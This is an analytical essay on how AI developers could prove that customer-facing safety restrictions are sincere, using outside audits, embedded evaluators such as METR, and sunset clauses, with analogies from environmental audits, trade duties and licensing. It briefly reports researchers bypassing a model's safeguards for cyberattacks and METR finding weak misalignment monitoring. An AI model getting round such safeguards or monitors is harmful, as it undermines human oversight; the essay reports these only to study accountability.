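Anyone with an iPhone can see Apple's consent screens, so the German authority could compare them with other companies' screens. An AI developer's restriction is harder to inspect. A customer can see that Fable has handed a request to another model, but only Anthropic knows how often this happens to other customers and what the managers who approved the restriction wrote to one another. *Outside review* lets someone the developer doesn't control examine the restriction, the grounds for it and its effects. An excluding developer has more to fear from review than a sincere one, so agreeing to it can be a costly signal. The strength of the signal depends on what the reviewer may examine, how often the reviewer would catch an excluding developer, and what happens to a developer that is caught.

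### What a reviewer can check

A developer that restricts its model for safety claims that the danger exists, that the restriction reduces it, and that the restriction excludes no more people than necessary.

A reviewer has to test the model to check whether the danger is real. Anthropic fears that Fable could speed up other companies' frontier research. A reviewer could give two groups of engineers the same research tasks, let only one group use Fable, and compare how long they take. Anthropic's records of how much its own research has sped up would also help.

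The reviewer could check whether the restriction works by repeating the experiment with the model that restricted customers get, currently Opus 5. If the engineers are nearly as fast with Opus 5, or with another company's model, the restriction protects very little. The reviewer should also try to get past the classifier by rewording requests, as a determined customer would.

The reviewer needs records that only the developer has to check whether the restriction is too broad. The most useful are block rates, the share of requests that the classifier stops, for each type of customer. Suppose a university laboratory and a start-up with a rival chatbot send equally advanced questions about training infrastructure. If the classifier stops the start-up's questions far more often, danger is a poor explanation for the difference. The reviewer could also compare exemption decisions for applicants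 with equally good safeguards, but Anthropic has no exemption program for AI developers, so there would be little to compare. Internal documents may show whether staff proposed a narrower restriction and why managers rejected it.

The breadth of a restriction is the best evidence of the developer's motive. A developer that wants to exclude competitors may well choose a restriction that works against a real danger, because the danger makes a good excuse. But unnecessary breadth increases the competitive gain without making anyone safer, so a sincere developer has no reason to want it. A sincere developer may still make a restriction too broad by building a classifier in a hurry, and a developer that wants to exclude competitors may happen to choose a narrow restriction. Even a careful reviewer will therefore sometimes misjudge motive.

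Reviews of AI developers in 2026 have mostly been about danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses whether its models might act against people's wishes and how the company monitors and contains them internally. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed that part of the report and the part on automated research. Its reviews are relevant to whether some safeguards work, but those safeguards mainly limit Anthropic's own models and staff. None of METR's reviews focuses on which customers the Fable restriction blocks or whether a narrower restriction would be enough.

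### When agreeing to a review is informative

Suppose that being believed is worth 9 to either kind of developer, as in the earlier example, but outsiders believe a developer only if its restriction passes a review. A finding that the restriction excludes rivals unnecessarily costs the developer 20, perhaps in fines and lost customers. The reviewer catches excluding developers 60% of the time and wrongly faults sincere ones 10% of the time. Accepting the review is then worth

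0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 20 = −8.4

to an excluding developer, and

0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1

to a sincere one. Only the sincere developer accepts. If the reviewer catches just 20% of excluding developers, accepting is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 to them, so both kinds accept and outsiders learn nothing from the acceptance.

In general, let *B* be the worth of being believed, *F* the cost of an adverse finding, and *p* the developer's chance of receiving one. The developer accepts when (1 − *p*)*B* > *pF*, which is the same as

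*p* < *B*/(*B* + *F*).

Here the cutoff is 9/29, or about 31%. The review separates the two kinds of developer if an excluding developer's chance of an adverse finding is above the cutoff and a sincere developer's is below it.

| Excluding developers caught | Sincere developers wrongly faulted | Cost of an adverse finding | Excluding developer's balance | Sincere developer's balance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
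| 60% | 10% | 20 | −8.4 | +6.1 | Separating: only the sincere developer accepts |
| 20% | 10% | 20 | +3.2 | +6.1 | Pooling: both accept |
| 20% | 10% | 40 | −0.8 | +4.1 | Separating: only the sincere developer accepts |
| 60% | 40% | 20 | −8.4 | −2.6 | Pooling: both refuse |
| 60% | 10% | 0 | +3.6 | +8.1 | Pooling: both accept |

A larger penalty can make up for a weak reviewer. With a 20% catch rate, any penalty above 36 deters developers whose aim is to exclude others, but one above 81 also deters sincere developers. A reviewer who often wrongly faults sincere developers deters them too, which is one reason not to let a rival company do the reviewing.

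In the last row, an adverse finding does not harm the developer. This could happen if the developer can stop the reviewer from publishing and nobody else knows that a review took place. An excluding developer then risks nothing by submitting to a review.

When sincere developers and developers who use safety restrictions to exclude others both accept outside review, outsiders can still learn something from the result. But if 90% of the sincere developers and 80% of the others pass, a pass raises the probability that a developer is sincere only from 50% to 53%.

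In the separating outcome, only sincere developers accept a review, so every adverse finding must be a mistake. Outsiders who realized this would ignore the findings. The penalty would then disappear, and developers whose real aim is exclusion would start to accept reviews too. A penalty that depends entirely on public opinion is therefore fragile, whereas a fine or a forfeited deposit would still cost the developer money whatever outsiders believed.

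The example also leaves out the harm a review could do to the developer. A developer that expects a reviewer to leak its trade secrets might refuse even if its restriction really is about safety, so a refusal is weaker evidence of exclusion than the table suggests.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

How many problems a reviewer catches depends partly on who hires them. Some of the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and a factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. But factories could shop around for an auditor known to be lenient. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common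 type of factory, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

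- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

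Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit, with many of the false readings just below it. The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Those plants faced the most risk from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

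Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives under the old system were a large part of the problem, not just the people it attracted. An AI evaluator's good character is reassuring, but incentives may also affect what the evaluator reports.

Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes together. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. Repeating an auditor's measurements does little good if the auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

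Legislators regulating AI could copy the central fund fairly easily, with developers paying into it and a public agency choosing the evaluators. In June, Anthropic proposed a similar system for assigning evaluators. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because no instrument measures whether a restriction is broader than it needs to be. But a second reviewer could send the same requests to Fable from several kinds of customer account and compare the block rates with those in the first reviewer's report.

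### The chemical industry's attempt to police itself

American chemical companies once tried to restore public trust with very little outside review. In 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, their trade association created a program called Responsible Care. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but set no targets for pollution. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but in principle it could comply by using less office paper.

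Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The program didn't require anyone outside the company to check the assessment. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox compared member companies with non-members to test two theories. Some scholars thought that shame, shared values and the exchange of good ideas would improve members' conduct even without penalties. Others expected companies to benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could overcome the pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

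They also describe how such a program can become a "smoke screen". Without it, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use the differences to identify poor performers. Once all the companies join, they look alike. A voluntary safety label for AI developers could therefore leave outsiders knowing less than before if nobody checked the companies using it.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems with self-regulation programs. Poor performers may join to hide their records (adverse selection), members may neglect the work once they have joined (moral hazard), and a company can benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others (free riding). A developer trying to exclude rivals could do all three.

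The industry later tightened the program. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security program now included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise, and that the more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance.

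This supports outside checks but doesn't establish that they reduced pollution. Lenox told the Chronicle that the whole chemical industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency, so a drop in pollution after certification could be part of that trend. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence because it compared randomly chosen groups over the same two years.

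### Evaluators inside Anthropic

AI developers have begun to show outside evaluators far more than they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on 15 October, announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluating the company, which was in early talks with others.

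EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain agreed categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

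Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can examine such material and report a conclusion without releasing the details. This would suit a review of motive particularly well, since companies keep private the kind of records that might show that a restriction is too broad. Evaluators who can see the training schedule might also be able to tell whether Anthropic's six-week delay was a real sacrifice.

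Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reviewers need the right expertise as well as access, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Results are easier to compare when the same evaluator examines several companies. METR did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside those companies.

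### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Before METR moved into the offices, it had been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that its models at the time, up to Claude Opus 4.6, carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crude to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

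In that last criticism, METR suggested that Anthropic was giving too little thought to acceleration, which makes the worry behind the Fable restriction look more reasonable. A month later, Anthropic cited the same February report when it explained why it didn't want to help other developers build powerful systems. METR's criticism isn't evidence of whether Anthropic would have acted on the worry without a commercial reason.

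In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. The three METR researchers worked only from an internal version of the August report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact their review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

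Jurkovic and colleagues admitted they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which means they were unsure of their catch rate in the arithmetic above. This limits how much reassurance anyone can take from their agreement with Anthropic.

The fuller access produced two more reports on 5 November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

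The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measures how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it had cut confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers".

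Anthropic gave the same reason for restricting Fable, and it is just as ambiguous here. The review might have settled part of the argument about that restriction, but it came with a second restriction that outsiders can't interpret either.

METR reduced the problem by listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers at least know roughly what is missing, and that METR's conclusions rest on it. Letting METR or a third party decide whether a passage belongs in a redactable category would reduce the problem further. A sincere developer might still want the final say over dangerous details, but it would have less reason to insist on it for merely commercial information.

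### How independent the evaluators are

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its services, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a grantmaker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that the link is partly guesswork. METR has about 35 employees and is much smaller than Anthropic.

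Karpf also objects that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and have the same skills, but earn a fifth as much, will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much as the engineers, the money will probably come from people invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal.

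METR's published work is some evidence against these suspicions. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to report a miscounted survey answer or call the misalignment case far from adequate. Still, METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of its reviews of the company's risk reports this year. The risks may have been low, but outsiders can't estimate how often a reviewer catches problems from only the cases it passed, and nobody has published repeat measurements of METR's work like those in Gujarat.

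The social ties may matter more for a review of motive than for the reviews METR has done so far. People who worry about the same dangers as Anthropic are well placed to judge whether a model is dangerous. But they may be less inclined to ask whether a restriction on competitors goes too far, since they may want AI development to slow anyway. A competition economist would routinely ask that question but might be a poor judge of the danger. A developer could make a review of its restriction more convincing by inviting both.

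### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

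The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

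Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts, because the information is confidential. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, but one that wanted to silence its critics would also describe their conduct as a leak. Whichever account is right, evaluators will hear less and catch fewer problems if other employees conclude that speaking frankly to them could get an employee fired.

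A developer could lower this risk by agreeing in writing, in advance, what its staff may tell an evaluator, and by letting someone independent judge any alleged breach. Such an agreement would do little harm to a company with nothing to hide. A developer using the restriction to exclude others would be more reluctant, because a single employee who remembered why managers rejected a narrower restriction could do it serious damage.

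### Review without penalties

Many critics of embedded evaluators think a review doesn't bind a company unless somebody can punish it. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the institutions they oversee. Karpf replies that banks admit these examiners only because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. Gyges points out that Anthropic can ask METR to leave. METR's main power is to publish, while a drug regulator can withhold the authorization a company needs to sell its product.

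The arithmetic supports this objection if an adverse finding does the developer no harm, because an excluding developer then loses nothing by accepting a review. But a finding can do harm without a legal penalty if customers, investors or legislators act on it. It is unclear how much METR's criticism has harmed Anthropic. The company sold shares to the public about a month after the October review, so the criticism was evidently not ruinous.

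A review can also correct a company without punishing it. After criticizing the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them. A company loses little by correcting a report, but it has much more reason to resist a finding that it should narrow a restriction it profits from.

Private review of American nuclear plants had some force because the companies' industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could pass its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator. King and Lenox note that it did so twice, and that in one case the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. AI evaluators could have a similar right to send adverse findings to a competition authority or safety agency. They wouldn't need any power to punish developers themselves, and a developer that expelled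 them would draw the regulator's attention.

Amodei's proposed law would partly achieve this by making embedded evaluators compulsory and letting the government block models. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. The details of that proposal will be better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than its support for the principle. A sincere developer should be willing to let someone else choose the evaluators and decide on redactions.

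Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. From then on, submitting to one will reveal nothing about a covered developer's motive, because the law requires it. Outsiders will have to rely on the auditors' findings, which will help only if the audits cover restrictions on customers. If an audit covered them and could catch 60% of excluding developers while wrongly faulting 10% of sincere ones, a pass would raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to 69%. The Gujarat auditors' record suggests that the real figure will depend heavily on who picks the auditor and who pays.

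## Sunset clauses and other time limits

An audit can show that a restriction is reasonable today, but the danger behind it may fade while the restriction stays. Software companies patch the flaws a model could exploit, and developers build better safeguards. A developer that cared only about the danger would then want to lift its restriction, while one using it to hold rivals back would want to keep it and could usually find some remaining danger to cite. Outsiders can learn something about the motive earlier by asking the developer at the start to promise when the restriction will end.

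### Dates, conditions and reviews

A sunset clause usually sets an *expiry on a date*, so that the restriction ends on, say, 1 January 2028 unless someone renews it. An *expiry on a condition* ends the restriction when some event occurs, such as software makers patching every serious flaw the model found. A *periodic review* only obliges someone to reconsider the restriction at intervals.

The main difference between an expiry date and a periodic review is that a restriction with an expiry date ends if nobody acts, while one under review continues. If the expiry is conditional, how much it limits the developer depends on how precise the condition is and who decides whether it has been met. For example, "until it is safe" does little to limit a developer that decides for itself what counts as safe.

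### The cost of a two-year limit

Suppose that holding rivals back is worth 4 a year to an excluding developer, and that it discounts future gains at 20% a year, so that a gain of 1.2 next year is worth 1 today. An endless restriction is then worth 4/0.2 = 20. One that lasts two years is worth

4/1.2 + 4/1.2² = 6.1.

The excluding developer therefore loses 13.9 by agreeing to a two-year limit. If it gains 9 from being believed, as in the earlier examples, it refuses. A sincere developer that expects the danger to pass within two years, and plans to lift the restriction when it does, accepts because it loses nothing it planned to keep. Outsiders can then tell the two apart by whether they agree to the limit.

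The limit has to be fairly short. The excluding developer would accept a five-year limit, which would cost it only 8.0 because it cares less about profits so far away. It would refuse a limit shorter than the break-even length of about 4.4 years.

Renewal can ruin the test even when the limit is short. If the developer can make the restriction permanent after two years, and expects to manage this 90% of the time, the expected cost of the promise falls to a tenth of 13.9, or 1.4. Any developer would pay that to be believed. In general, if *r* is the chance of renewal, the limit separates the two kinds of developer only when

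(1 − *r*) × 13.9 > 9,

which requires *r* to be below about 35%.

The time limit works better if each renewal lasts only two years, after which the developer has to ask again. The second term is worth 6.1/1.44 today and happens with probability *r*, the third is worth 6.1/1.44² and happens with probability *r*², and so on. The whole restriction is then worth 6.1/(1 − *r*/1.44), and the limit still separates the two developers if *r* is below 64%.

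An expiry date also helps with the type shift problem, in which a company that was sincere about safety later changes. The restriction may give the company just as large a competitive advantage after the danger has passed, and a binding expiry date stops new managers from keeping the restriction for profit.

### Dangers that outlast the date

Even a sincere developer may refuse a fixed end date, because nobody knows when a danger will pass. Suppose the developer values the safety benefit at 5 a year more than the restriction costs it. If the danger turns out to be permanent, having to lift the restriction after two years loses the developer 17.4 in today's terms. It will accept the date if it thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is permanent, which makes the expected loss 3.5, but not if it thinks the chance is 60%, which makes the expected loss 10.4. Outsiders could not then distinguish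 its refusal from that of a developer using the restriction to exclude others.

One remedy is to allow renewal only if an outside reviewer finds that the danger remains. Suppose the reviewer is right 90% of the time, both when the danger remains and when it has passed. The table compares the possible arrangements, with the value of belief still set at 9. In every row but the last, renewal makes the restriction permanent. In the last row, the developer needs a new finding every two years, and the danger has the same chance of persisting each time.

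| Terms | Chance that the danger persists | Excluding developer's loss | Sincere developer's loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends for good after two years | 20% | 13.9 | 3.5 | Separating: only the sincere developer accepts |
| Ends for good after two years | 60% | 13.9 | 10.4 | Pooling: both refuse |
| Developer renews at will, and manages it 90% of the time | 20% | 1.4 | 0.3 | Pooling: both accept |
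| One outside finding | 20% | 10.3 | 0.3 | Separating: only the sincere developer accepts |
| One outside finding | 60% | 5.8 | 1.0 | Pooling: both accept |
| An outside finding every two years | 60% | 9.8 | Under 2 | Separating, narrowly: only the sincere developer accepts |

If a restriction expires unless an outside reviewer finds that the danger persists, a sincere developer won't have to lift it while it is still needed. But a developer that uses the restriction to exclude others for profit also benefits when the danger is likely to last, because an honest reviewer will then renew the restriction. With a single finding, this arrangement distinguishes the two developers only if the danger has less than about a 32% chance of persisting. Sunset clauses are therefore most informative when the danger should soon pass.

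These results depend on the reviewer being hard to persuade. Governments have run such reviews for decades, and their records give some idea of how often restrictions with expiry dates actually expire.

### Five-year reviews of import duties

An exporter *dumps* a product by selling it abroad for less than it charges at home. If dumping harms producers in the importing country, their government may put an anti-dumping duty on the imports. Such a duty is ambiguous in the same way as a developer's restriction, because it protects those producers from both an unfair practice and competition.

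Since 1995, World Trade Organization rules have required antidumping duties to end after five years unless a review finds that they are still needed. According to the US International Trade Commission's page *Sunset Reviews*, the US government must revoke a duty unless the Department of Commerce finds that dumping would probably continue or recur, and the Commission finds the same about the harm to American industry.

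The rule made governments more likely to revoke duties after five years. In *Anti-Dumping Sunset Reviews*, De Melo, Cadot and Tumurchudur studied duties around the world from 1979 to 2005. They estimated that the likelihood of a government revoking a duty at the five-year point rose from between 0 and 2% before the agreement to 45% after it. Duties covered by the agreement also ended sooner on average.

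Even so, a duty that reaches a full review usually survives. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives figures for 2020 to 2024 totaling 74 duties confirmed after an expiry review and 2 ended. That 97% renewal rate excludes duties that lapsed because no producer asked for a review. Since 1985, 522 duties have lapsed this way, though only 2 did in 2024.

US agencies began 685 reviews in the ten years to September 2008, according to USITC's *Five-Year (“Sunset”) Review Status* (2008). In 126 cases no domestic company responded to the notice, so the duty ended. The Commission voted to keep the duty in 385 cases, or 56% of the total. That rate is too high for the example with a single renewal, but low enough for the one with repeated two-year terms.

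Duties survived more often when they faced little opposition. The Commission kept 66% of duties in full reviews (272 of 412) and 96% in expedited reviews (113 of 118), which it generally holds when one side barely takes part. Some of that gap may exist because exporters with a weak case don't bother to contest a duty. Still, a review of an AI restriction would be more trustworthy if the developers it excludes could afford to take part.

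A European case about corrosion-resistant steel shows how hard it can be to judge whether a measure is still needed. The duty on Chinese steel began in February 2018, and the European steel association asked for a review when it was about to expire. By 2022 Chinese imports had virtually disappeared, which could mean that the danger had passed or that the duty was working. The reviewers had to predict what exporters would do if the duty ended. No Chinese producer cooperated, so the European Commission used the facts it had, including production costs from Mexico, and renewed the duty for five years.

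A reviewer of an AI restriction would have the same trouble. If nobody has used a restricted model to attack a power grid, the model may be harmless or the restriction may be preventing attacks. It would help to test the model directly, which trade officials can't do with Chinese steel exporters.

Repeated renewals can make a time-limited measure nearly permanent. European officials opened a case on Chinese tungsten carbide in December 1988, and a 33% duty was still in force in March 2026, according to a list from the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *European Union* (2026). They renewed the duty for five years in June 2017 and again in August 2023, more than six years later. *How Long are Five Years?* explains such gaps. Most of the 21 jurisdictions that have imposed more than 50 anti-dumping duties start the new five years only when the review finishes, so the time the review takes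 is added to the five years.

A duty that lasts for decades may still be justified, because some exporters may go on dumping for that long. In November 2026 the USITC continued duties on steel nails from five countries after finding that imports would probably harm American producers again, and it may well have been right. But the European renewal rates suggest that an expiry date would be only a small obstacle to a company that wanted permanent protection, once it had secured a review.

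### State reviews of occupational licenses

American states have tried sunset reviews on occupational licensing, which is closer to the restrictions of AI developers. A license lets only qualified people work as, say, barbers or funeral directors. This may protect the public from bad work, but it also protects license holders from competition.

*The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) reports that about 36 states have passed sunset laws since the 1970s, under which officials periodically review licensing boards and other agencies. About half of those states later repealed or suspended the laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and money. Thornton and Timmons found only eight cases nationwide in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation, and in four of them people soon tried to bring the license back.

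Sunset reviews had little to do with ending most of the eight licenses. Courts struck down two of them. In several other cases, few people were left to defend the license: Virginia had four licensed naturopaths (practitioners of natural medicine), and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers. Colorado did act on sunset reviews when it stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981 and, after a 1994 review, egg candlers, who inspect eggs by holding them up to a light.

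The reviewers usually recommended keeping a license, and when they didn't, legislators usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditor recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times, and the legislature voted each time to keep the licenses. Reviewers in Maryland recommended ending forester licensing in 1982, 1992 and 2012, also without success.

Thornton and Timmons attribute this mainly to lobbying. License holders have a lot to lose from abolition and organize against it, while each customer would gain too little to notice. They also cite a ratchet effect described by the economist William White. A new license usually exempts people already in the trade, so it raises their wages only gradually, as others find it harder to join. Abolishing the license lets newcomers in at once, and wages may fall immediately, so license holders have more reason to fight abolition than they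 had to seek the license.

Reviewers seem much harder to persuade before a license exists. The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* analyzed nearly 500 "sunrise" reviews, in which state officials consider whether to license a new occupation, and found that about 80% did not recommend licensing. Legislatures usually followed that advice. The institute campaigns against licensing, and the occupations that most needed a license probably had one already, so the contrast with sunset reviews is weaker than it looks. Still, it suggests that anyone who wants a sunset clause to work should make the developer justify the restriction as if it were new.

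If a measure needs a fresh decision to continue, it can lapse for lack of political support even when it is useful. Since 1962 the United States had helped workers who lost their jobs to imports. The program's authorization expired on 30 June 2022, and Congress had not renewed it by the end of 2024, according to USITC. Petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting in March 2025. A sincere developer could reasonably fear that a law protecting the public from a dangerous model would lapse the same way, particularly if nobody profited from it enough to lobby for its renewal.

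### Two pauses in biology

Scientists have twice stopped their own research while they worked out how dangerous it was. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They were worried about experiments that would, for example, give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert genes from viruses that cause tumors in animals.

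Under the letter's terms, the pause would last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. This condition was vague, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers knew when they would have to decide. In February 1975, at the Asilomar conference center in California, they replaced the general pause, which had lasted about seven months, with precautions that were stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk, and they continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments.

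The second pause began in January 2012, after laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Thirty-nine flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while they explained its benefits and governments discussed the risks. The pause instead lasted until January 2013, when the researchers ended it only for countries that had decided on safety rules.

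The researchers who extended the 60-day pause were holding back their own work. They had good reason to finish early, so the delay is better evidence of caution than of an ulterior motive, and anyone who had treated the deadline as a test of honesty would have misjudged them. An AI developer that extends a restriction on its competitors doesn't deserve the same benefit of the doubt. But it could make the same honest mistake about how long the problem will take, particularly if it picks the date in the middle of a controversy.

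The pauses also ended because the people who made the decision wanted to get back to work. A developer that profits from its restriction has no such incentive to end it, so the biologists' success with vague conditions is a poor guide to how the developer would behave.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known early case in AI involved periodic review. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam, and it promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

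By then the restriction served little purpose. In August two graduate students had published a copy of GPT-2 of about the same size, so OpenAI could no longer keep such a model from spammers or competitors. OpenAI also had no commercial product based on GPT-2 to protect. Lifting the restriction after nine months was sensible, but a company would have done the same whether its motive was safety or commercial advantage.

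On 7 April 2026, Anthropic limited a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners under a program called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that it was offering the model on the same terms.

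Anthropic set no date for ending the restriction. The website Gaugr quotes it as saying that it had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally but hoped eventually to let users deploy models of that class safely. At most, this meant the restriction would end once Anthropic decided its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic made that decision within nine weeks, and put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Goldman reported that the company had told Fortune it was confident in the new guardrails.

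On 12 June, according to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic announced that the American government had ordered it to deny Fable to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending access for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such tricks, and that Fable's safeguards were substantially better than those of any earlier model.

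Both statements may be true, but they don't settle whether the safeguards were good enough for release. Anthropic had not published a standard that outsiders could have used to judge this in advance. A clear standard, such as a maximum success rate for outside testers trying to get past the safeguards, would have given the company and the government something definite to argue about.

Outsiders can learn little from the episode about whether Anthropic wanted to exclude rivals, because withholding Mythos from the public kept Anthropic from selling it to most customers. When a restriction costs the developer a lot of money, the main risk is that the developer will lift it too soon, and a sunset clause would increase that risk. Sunset clauses are useful for restrictions that cost little or are profitable, which the developer might otherwise never lift.

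Part of the Mythos restriction remains. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on the personal site mythos.one, reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, was available only to vetted organizations.

### End dates on current restrictions

No leading AI developer appears to have set an expiry date for a restriction it currently places on customers. Anthropic announced none for its restrictions on access to the Mythos models or for its limit on frontier AI research with Fable. Where developers' terms of service ban building competing models, the ban normally lasts as long as the terms do.

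Anthropic has set time limits on some of the restrictions it places on itself, such as the 14-day wait and the training delay. It can evidently write such limits, including one with an option to extend it if the work isn't finished.

An expiry date on a single model would mean little, however. Suppose the gain from keeping rivals away from Fable 5 falls by 80% a year as better models appear. A two-year restriction would then capture 96% of the gain from a permanent one, so a developer trying to exclude rivals would give up little by promising to lift it after two years. It could also apply the same restriction to each new model, as Anthropic has already done with Fable 5.1 and 5.2. An expiry date would be informative only if it lifted the restriction on a type of work, such as building training infrastructure, for the developer's newest model as well as its old ones.

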